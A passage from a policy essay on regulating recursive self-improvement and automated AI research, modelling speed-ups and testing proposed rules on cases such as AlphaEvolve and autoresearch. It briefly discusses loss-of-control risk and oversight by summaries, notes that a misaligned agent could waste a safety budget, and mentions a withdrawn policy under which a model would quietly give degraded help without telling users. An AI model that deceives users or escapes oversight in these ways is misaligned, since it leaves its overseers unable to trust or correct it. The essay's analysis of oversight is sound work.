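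The 1.9 figure depends on how METR did the analysis. Other analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make Anthropic's later rise look too steep. Another possibility METR raises is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its own trend might be the better guide.

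METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the earlier rate of progress is 1 and the present rate is 1.9, AI would account for about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, or for 0.32 of a 0.4 increase if the true rate is 1.4. Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

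Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

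A factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

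Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that higher benchmark scores mean much for self-improvement, because a program can check the answers to most benchmark problems and laboratories now train models on such problems. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which agents were given the research questions from unpublished conference papers, and the papers' human authors graded the agents' work. The agents could build the experiments but kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed. Salvaggio also calls METR's report "commissioned" and METR close to the industry. Some suspicion is fair when a company is about to sell shares to the public, though Anthropic didn't pay for the report.

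This is a good objection to predictions that AI will soon improve itself without people, but a much weaker one to the worry that AI could speed up research that people still direct. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and people can supply the judgment that the agents in the experiment lacked.

The acceleration happened while people were still in charge, so a ban on full autonomy would have stopped none of the work in Anthropic's automation index. A literal experiment-choice test might have stopped some of it, but nobody has published how much of the speed-up came from agents that chose their own experiments. METR (2026) had already objected in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report overlooked the possibility of large acceleration before full automation.

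Cotra estimates how much AI must have sped up researchers' work to double the pace of progress. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as methods, so the methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments on chips matter equally for finding better methods, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find. Thomas Kwa of METR uses Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code to infer a lower bound, that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output (Kwa, 2026). This assumes the code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and others at METR disagree.

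### A hundred people doing the work of ten thousand

Anthropic describes three possible futures in its essay on automation. Progress might stall, or AI might begin to build its own successors. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading into a future between these two, in which AI does most of the development while people set research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000, or even 100,000.

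Fast self-improvement wouldn't require AI to have good research taste. Anthropic estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, so people who hand over the rest to AI can steer many more projects than before.

But people would have little time to steer at these speeds. Suppose setting direction used to take 5% of a 40-hour week, or two hours. If each person now does the work of 100, they have 24 minutes in total to direct what used to be a week's work. If each does the work of 1,000, they have less than two and a half minutes. By Amdahl's law, people who still spent two hours directing that much work could speed it up at most 20-fold. To reach Anthropic's figures, they would have to decide much faster or leave all but the largest questions to AI.

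### A simple model of the feedback

A small model shows how much a human decision might slow such a company. Let *A* be the capability of its AI and *R* the total research it has done so far, and suppose that

*A* = *R*<sup>*r*</sup> and d*R*/d*t* = *kA*.

The exponent *r*, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times capability doubles when total research doubles. The other equation, in which *k* is a constant, means that AI twice as capable does research twice as fast.

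To double *A*, the company has to multiply *R* by 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before, but the AI now works twice as fast, so the time needed changes by a factor of

2<sup>1/*r*</sup>/2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>.

For *r* = 1.2, this is 0.89. If the first doubling takes 120 days, the eleventh takes 120 × 2<sup>−10/6</sup> ≈ 38 days.

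Suppose the law requires human approval after every doubling, and each approval takes *d* days. The eleventh doubling then takes 38 + *d* days, or 43 days if *d* is five. Five-day approvals barely slow the company down, adding 50 days to the roughly 750 it needs for the first ten doublings, which multiply capability about a thousandfold.

In the long run, *d* matters more. Without it, the doublings become so short that capability reaches infinity after about 1,100 days, which means the model no longer describes anything possible. Including *d* makes every doubling take at least five days. But the research would take longer than the approval until the company had completed 28 doublings, a 270-million-fold improvement.

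These figures assume that people only give approval. A rule that people must choose every experiment would, if followed literally, slow a company down a great deal. With *r* at 1.2, the eleventh doubling takes about 320 times as much research as the first. If experiments stay the same size, choosing them also takes about 320 times as long, so one day of choosing during the first doubling becomes most of a year during the eleventh. The company would have a strong reason to have people approve experiments in ever larger batches, which would shrink the delay back towards a fixed *d*.

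Approving each new model may slow a company even less than approving each doubling. If a new model brings four doublings at once, a five-day approval adds only 1.25 days per doubling. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes doubling time from generation time, which is the time one cycle of AI improving its successor takes. If generation time has a minimum, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, but growth can still keep accelerating because each generation may improve by more than the last.

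Growth may accelerate even with a long delay. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) modelled a three-month wait between finding an improvement and using it in research. With *r* at about 1.39, the total number of doublings eventually doubled about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a company would go from AI 1,000 times as capable as today's to AI a million times as capable in about half a year. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast.

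### How large *r* is

The most useful estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, who studied past progress in three subfields of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports their central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1. The simple model gives very different results across this range:

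| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Eleventh doubling | Eleventh doubling with a five-day approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 679 days | 684 days |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 120 days | 125 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 days | 43 days |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 4.5 days | 9.5 days |

At 1.9, a five-day wait for approval makes the eleventh doubling take more than twice as long. A fixed delay therefore has the most effect when progress is fastest, though a doubling every nine or ten days would still be far too fast for most institutions.

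Using averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates that fully automated research could make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. The calculation includes a second exponent for how research output changes with the number of researchers working at once. Its average value is 1.4, so doubling the researchers would more than double their output. This is surprising, since Ord notes that the standard theory puts the exponent at 1 or less because researchers duplicate each other's work. Setting the exponent to 1 gives the simple model above, in which the tenfold acceleration would take nearly two years with the same *r*.

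There is a serious case that *r* is below 1. Each doubling would then take longer than the last, and progress would fade unless the company kept adding chips or people. Ho and Whitfill's estimates may be too high because computing power was growing alongside software in the years they studied. The estimates also measure how efficiently laboratories train models, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on how efficiently the models run. The theory behind the estimates has mostly dealt with growth of a few percent a year, so it may not apply to growth this fast.

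Other considerations suggest a higher *r*. Most estimates leave out post-training and better tools, and one brilliant researcher may achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could. Whatever *r* is now, physical limits must eventually push it below 1. Genewein and colleagues expect these limits to bend the curve into an S shape, but say nobody knows when the limits will start to matter.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's findings as a sign that acceleration will continue, because METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent it. This is some evidence for a high *r*, but the doubling of Anthropic's pace doesn't show that *r* is above 1, because AI was taking over work from people during that year. The extra labour would speed up progress for a while even if *r* were 0.8.

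### Harms that human direction still reduces

Human direction does the most to prevent a loss of control. People who set the goals can end a line of research, keep a dangerous task away from agents, and move chips from capability research to safety. The power to move chips may become especially valuable. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that automation favours capability research over alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because a program can often score capability results but few alignment results. Agents told only to make measurable progress would probably neglect alignment, and a person can correct for that by moving chips to it.

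Speed weakens this protection. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents could produce about 10<sup>12</sup> tokens a day, roughly ten thousand times what 1,000 full-time readers could read. People would have to direct the research from summaries, and AI would write most of them.

Moving chips to safety research may not be enough either. Li and colleagues modelled a company that gives a fixed share of its research effort to overseeing AI. In most cases, whether oversight kept up with capability in the long run depended on how strongly each kind of research responded to extra effort and how quickly its ideas ran out, not on the size of the share. A larger share could still give people more time, which may be what they need most.

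Human direction does much less to help society adapt. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and inject them one person at a time. Having humans choose the AI research experiments would not help a hospital facing a new virus.

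Keeping humans in charge also doesn't prevent abuse of power, since the people in charge may be the ones abusing it. Anthropic acknowledges that the organizations in its human-directed future could carry out authoritarian surveillance, or manipulate whole populations with messages tailored to each person. If 100 people can do the work of 100,000, there are also far fewer people who might refuse an order or report it.

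### Limits on pace

Someone who mainly fears rapid change has good reason to prefer a limit on pace. Ord mentions speed limits on how much capability may increase per month, and enforced pauses when models reach certain levels. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests allowing development to continue only if capability gains within a given period stay below a limit. In September 2026, while METR was still at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar call, quoted by Chan and Huamani, to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

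In the simple model, limiting the pace means adding an approval delay that grows as research speeds up. To keep every doubling at 120 days with *r* at 1.2, a regulator would have to add 13 days to the second doubling and 82 to the eleventh. A law could do this by setting both a minimum time between new models and a maximum gain for each. With only one of these limits, developers could still go too fast, either by making enormous jumps between models or by taking small steps every day.

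The hardest part of limiting the pace is measuring it. If the legal limit were 1.5 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would exceed it under METR's main estimate of 1.9 but comply under the estimate of 1.4 that includes other developers' models. METR needed eleven weeks inside the company to produce these estimates. The measured pace also depends on the scale. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A law would have to fix the scale in advance, and companies would then have a reason to make their models look worse on it. Generation times might be easier to check because they depend mostly on dates, and Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report them.

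Like a ban, a limit on pace would delay the benefits of AI, and a government could misuse it to slow every company except a favoured one. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It warns that if only careful companies slowed down, that might just let the least careful catch up.

Under a limit on pace, AI could still run all the research by itself, so a drafter who also fears a loss of control would need a second rule about human direction. The limit would make that rule easier to follow. With *r* at 1.2, it would give people 120 days to understand the eleventh doubling instead of 38.

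## Applying the tests to difficult cases

Whether a rule about human direction prohibits a particular project depends partly on how the drafter combines the two tests. A law could use the experiment-choice test alone or the training-input test alone. It could also prohibit only research that fails both tests, or any research that fails either.

### Four ways to combine the tests

Any of these rules will sometimes prohibit harmless work and sometimes allow dangerous work. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI research projects, 20 of them dangerous. Each test catches 80% of the dangerous projects and wrongly prohibits 20% of the harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

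| Rule | Dangerous projects allowed (of 20) | Harmless projects prohibited (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Either test alone | 4 | 196 |
| Prohibited only if it fails both | 7 | 39 |
| Prohibited if it fails either | 1 | 353 |

The percentages are invented, but a rule that prohibits only projects failing both tests will always prohibit the least work, and a rule that prohibits projects failing either test will always prohibit the most. In practice the gap would be smaller because the same projects would often fail both tests. A laboratory that lets agents choose its experiments probably also lets them write training data.

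The two single-test rules may be wrong equally often, but in different cases. The experiment-choice test misses training data that no one has read, while the training-input test misses agents that direct research without adding to a training set.

A ban could prohibit too much. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits that the Sanders-Casar bill would ban. Prosecutors probably wouldn't charge everyone who broke such a law, so they would in effect decide what it prohibited.

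### Six verdicts

Two of the six cases below involve real systems. AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's agent for finding better algorithms. Autoresearch is a small program that lets an agent tune a language model overnight. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published it in March 2026.

The verdicts depend on the exact wording of the tests. Suppose a project fails the experiment-choice test if agents spend more than 20 chip-hours on experiments before a person next checks and approves what they plan to try and why. The 20-chip-hour limit is arbitrary. Suppose also that a project fails the training-input test if AI-written tasks, data or reward code enter a model's training without human review. Review means reading every practice environment, every change to the reward code and a random sample of everything else.

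| Case | Experiment-choice test alone | Training-input test alone | Must fail both | Must fail either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent fixes training code at a person's request | Permitted: a person chose the job | Permitted: the fix doesn't affect what the model learns from | Permitted | Permitted |
| AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of Gemini, the model family it runs on | Prohibited: the system chooses what to try | Permitted: the code runs faster but the training material is the same | Permitted | Prohibited |
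| Autoresearch tunes a small open model overnight | Permitted: one night uses about 10 chip-hours | Permitted: the agent can't change the data or the scoring | Permitted | Permitted |
| AI writes and filters practice tasks under a recipe that people approved | Permitted: the pipeline carries out a fixed plan | Prohibited: nobody has reviewed the tasks | Permitted | Prohibited |
| AI leads all the work on reward design in a laboratory with a moderate average | Prohibited: agents choose every experiment | Prohibited: unreviewed reward code trains the next model | Prohibited | Prohibited |
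| A full loop runs with one human signature per generation | Prohibited: the signer sees only the finished model | Prohibited: the signer hasn't reviewed the data | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The rule that requires both failures gives the most sensible results here. It prohibits only the two cases in which AI both directs the research and shapes the next model unchecked. But it is also the easiest rule to get around, because a laboratory has to correct only one failure.

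### Repairs and faster code

Huxiu notes that OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to monitor and debug training during that model's own development. This first case is easy because somebody asked for a particular repair. Finding out why a job crashes doesn't change the direction of the research, although broad definitions would call it self-improvement.

A standing instruction for an agent to keep a training run healthy is harder to judge. The agent might skip a batch of data that causes errors, or lower the learning rate, and either would change the resulting model. A person should have to read changes like these, even if the agent records them as repairs.

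Public descriptions of automated work are rarely precise enough to show whether it passes the experiment-choice test. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's statement that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running experiments as directed by humans. This work passes if a person directs each experiment, but most of it probably fails if a person only states a goal.

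AlphaEvolve is harder to classify. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which two Gemini models write candidate programs. The faster model generates a wide range of ideas, and the stronger one makes better suggestions. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each program, and a database uses the scores to select which programs the models build on next. AlphaEvolve found a way to divide up a large matrix multiplication that made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

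These gains are valuable to Google but small as self-improvement. By Amdahl's law, the multiplication must have taken about 5% of the training time, since 0.01/(1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.053. Eliminating it entirely would shorten training by only about 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1%.

People also kept a good deal of control. VentureBeat quotes Alexander Novikov of DeepMind as saying that the team tries to identify the critical pieces worth speeding up. When AlphaEvolve proposed a change to a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, the chip's designers checked that it was correct. Prohibiting this work would be a mistake for a drafter who mainly fears losing control, but one who fears speed might still favor prohibition, because Chen and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development.

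The verdict should apply to a particular use of AlphaEvolve, not to the whole system. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and says it has driven advances in synthetic data generation. If AlphaEvolve designs a generator whose output trains the next Gemini, and nobody reviews that output, that use also fails the training-input test.

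### One night of autoresearch

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) divides the work between three files. The first prepares the data and scores the model, and nobody changes it. The second contains the model and its training code, which the agent edits. The third contains the agent's instructions, which a person writes. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the score improves, and tries again.

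In one overnight run the agent completed 126 experiments, or about 10.5 hours of training on one chip. Karpathy later let an agent run for two days, and it tried about 700 changes. At five minutes each, those changes would take about 58 chip-hours, so the longer run would fail the experiment-choice test, even though it was more dangerous only in that it went on longer. Any fixed allowance will produce results like this, and a drafter can only try to set it where the mistakes do little harm.

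Kahn (2026) points out in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that this wasn't quite self-improvement, because the agent was tuning a different and much less sophisticated model. Some critics thought it was little more than AutoML, a family of methods that laboratories have used for years to search automatically for better model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that an agent that writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments is far more powerful. The criticism is still useful to drafters, because a literal ban on machine-chosen experiments would also cover the older methods, which often vary settings at random.

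### Practice tasks under an approved recipe

In the fourth case, people approved the recipe, but the tasks can change while the recipe stays the same. Chen and colleagues describe systems in which one model writes problems and another learns to solve them. The first model tends to settle on a narrow range of problems that earn it a reward, and the second runs out of useful practice. Someone who read a hundred tasks in the first week might have found nothing wrong.

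An inspector should compare tasks from early and late in the run. If the pipeline also changes its own recipe in response to the model's scores, it has begun to choose experiments, and the work may fail both tests.

### AI-led research and the full loop

The fifth case fails every rule only if the law applies to each line of research separately. A law that applied to the laboratory's average would permit it. If the agents worked on chip efficiency instead of reward design, the project would pass the training-input test, so a rule that prohibits only projects that fail both tests would also permit it.

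*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He et al., 2026) describes a real project of this kind at Amazon, the automated post-training system that came eighth on a public leaderboard. In each round, eight identical agents started from a workspace people had checked. One repeated the standard recipe to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change. Another agent summarized the results, and a "meta agent" rewrote the plan for the next round under instructions it could not edit. The project fails both tests because the agents chose the experiments and changed the training data with no human involvement between set-up and final submission.

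But every round started from the original workspace rather than from the previous winner. The models the project produced did none of the research, so the improvement could not compound. All four rules would still prohibit the project. A drafter who wants to prohibit only compounding improvement would have to add a third condition, that the new model works on its own successor.

In the sixth case, the new model is put to use after one person signs an approval. Whether this is permitted depends on the legal meaning of the signature. If approving a finished model counts as choosing the experiments behind it and selecting its training data, all four rules permit the full loop.

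A yes-or-no approval supplies at most one bit of information, however many thousands of experiments went into the model. If the signer approves 95% of models, it supplies about 0.29 bits on average. The signature is still useful because the signer can keep a bad model out of use, but it doesn't make up for a lack of human decisions during the research.

### What an inspector would ask for

The table lists the main evidence in each case and a fact that would change at least one verdict.

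| Case | Evidence | Fact that would change a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Repair on request | The request, the agent's transcript, and the code change with its review | The agent changed the reward code and nobody read the change |
| AlphaEvolve | Who wrote the problem and the scoring program, the computing used, and tests of the new code | A person approved the plan for every 20 chip-hours of search |
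| Autoresearch | The chip log, the instruction file, and a list of where the results went | The agent ran for two days |
| Practice tasks | The recipe, the data manifest, the review records, and tasks from early and late in the run | A person reviewed every environment and a sample of the rest |
| AI-led reward design | Ratings for this project alone, the transcripts in which hypotheses first appear, and the reward code used in training | People read every change to the reward code before the next model trained on it |
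| One signature per generation | What the signer saw and for how long, past refusals, and results from planted flaws | The law counts the signature as choosing and selecting |

Evidence on autoresearch is the easiest to collect because the agent logs everything it tries. For reward design, it is much harder to collect because the inspector must trace an idea from an agent's transcript to a training run that may have happened months later.

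### Small models, universities and safety research

Sanders and Casar would let "no person or entity" develop superintelligence. That wording is unlikely to affect students, because their small models fall far short of the prohibited abilities. A rule about how people do research would not automatically exclude small projects, because anyone with one suitable chip can run autoresearch.

An exemption for small models could also cover research at large laboratories, which test their ideas on small models. The roughly 20 improvements that Karpathy's agent found also worked on larger models, according to VentureBeat. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's standard from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or by 11%. Kahn quotes Karpathy as predicting that every frontier laboratory will use this method, with agents tuning small models and promoting the best ideas to larger ones while humans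 "(optionally) contribute on the edges".

Karpathy is now in a position to try it. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he joined Anthropic in May to help launch a team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research. A blanket exemption for small models would cover much of what such a team does. A better exemption would last only while the results stayed out of large models. Agents could tune small models freely, but a person would have to examine each change before a laboratory tried it on a model above a set size. The same would apply to changes the laboratory found in a hobbyist's published work.

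Universities should probably get no exemption of their own, because a company could pay one to run its automated research. A computing threshold would protect nearly all academic work anyway, as well as ordinary businesses. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) mentions optimizing a large AI model's training architecture as the sort of problem customers face. The payments company Klarna has already used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Stopping Klarna from doing this would do very little to reduce the dangers of frontier research.

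Anthropic had trouble drawing a similar line in June 2026. It announced that its model Fable 5 would give less effective help with frontier AI development and would not tell users when it did so. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Researchers objected, and Anthropic withdrew the policy. Even users the restriction never affected might have wondered whether it had caused a poor answer. Researchers should be able to find out in advance whether a legal exemption covers them.

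Willison (2026) also quotes a much narrower rule from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, but everyone else could use it for that purpose. Howard argues that the frontier then couldn't advance. But the second-ranked laboratory could use the top model to overtake the first. The prohibition would then apply to the new leader instead, so the two could take turns advancing the frontier indefinitely. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement at all, and offered the rule as a criticism of Anthropic.

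Safety research has the strongest claim to an exemption, but a laboratory could call a lot of other work safety research. One compromise would relax the experiment-choice test for safety projects and keep the training-input test. Agents could then still have chosen every experiment in Claude's April project on supervising stronger models, but people would have had to review any code or data from it before Anthropic used them to train a new model. People would still need to check the findings, since a misaligned agent could waste a safety budget without putting anything into a training set.

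### Who has to prove what

Chen and colleagues find essentially no technical literature on how to demonstrate that a training loop is not improving itself past a threshold. If the law required laboratories to prove this, even honest ones would fail. Laboratories can prove narrower things, such as who approved an experiment and who reviewed a batch of data.

The law could therefore require a record for each decision, and treat an experiment without one as an agent's choice. This should take little extra work when research is automated, since each agent in A-Evolve-Training already produced a record of what it changed, how the model scored and what went wrong. Human decisions are more likely to go unrecorded, so a laboratory where people choose the experiments might have more trouble proving it than one that records decisions automatically. A short grace period for supplying missing records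 would help, if the inspector checked the late ones against the agents' transcripts.

Criminal cases need a different rule. According to Stan, Khanna's bill would carry criminal penalties. A missing form is poor evidence for sending someone to prison. A regulator could order a project to stop because its records were missing, and the laboratory would bear the burden of proof, since a mistaken order would delay its work by some weeks. In a criminal case, a mistake could send an innocent person to prison, so the government would have to prove that someone knowingly broke the rule or falsified a record.

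Regulators also have to decide how strongly to react to incomplete evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology set up its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* partly because there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause in development. Until there is, it makes sense to begin with closer monitoring, which does the least damage if the suspicion is wrong. Huxiu's proposal would also require liability insurance matched to a system's level of autonomy, which would give insurers their own reason to look at the records.

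### Passing without changing the work

A laboratory that runs the full loop could try to make it legal without giving up any part of it. If the law prohibits only research that fails both tests, the laboratory would correct whichever failure is cheaper to fix. It might hire people to read every environment and a sample of the data, which could take a small team a few weeks per generation, and let agents keep choosing all the experiments.

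If the law uses the experiment-choice test, the laboratory could add human approvals. If two people split the approval of 1,000 agent-run experiments a week, each has 4.8 minutes per experiment, even if they spend their whole 40-hour week on approvals. The laboratory could also describe a long automated search as one experiment with 10,000 parts. Or it could adopt Karpathy's division of files and argue that people choose the research because they write the instructions, even if an agent drafts them.

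To satisfy the training-input test, a laboratory might have an AI write a program that generates tasks, instead of having the AI write the tasks directly. A person could read and approve a 200-line program, which could then produce a million arithmetic problems. This may be a real improvement, even though it looks like a trick, because someone who understands the program knows what kinds of problems it can produce. Nobody can know that about a million tasks written directly by a model. The law should allow this approach where the program is short and simple, but not where the program calls a model to write the tasks.

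Huxiu proposes splitting the stages of evaluation so that no single system can close the loop. This would rule out a model that proposes, tests and approves a change. But a laboratory could comply by giving the stages to three copies of the same model, which would tend to miss the same errors. The separation is a much stronger safeguard if a person, or at least a model from another developer, does the evaluation.

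An inspector can look for empty reorganizations by comparing the laboratory's records from before and after the change. If people have started choosing experiments, some proposals should be dropped, others should come back altered, and jobs should wait longer to start. If approvals rise from zero to 1,000 a week but the chips still run the same jobs at the same times, the approvals probably have no effect.

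But perhaps the agents' proposals were good and the approvers agreed with them. To find out, the regulator could let a random tenth of the small experiments skip approval for a month. Specialists would then judge all the month's experiments without knowing which ones a person had approved. If they saw no difference between the two groups, the laboratory would have to show what its approvers contribute.
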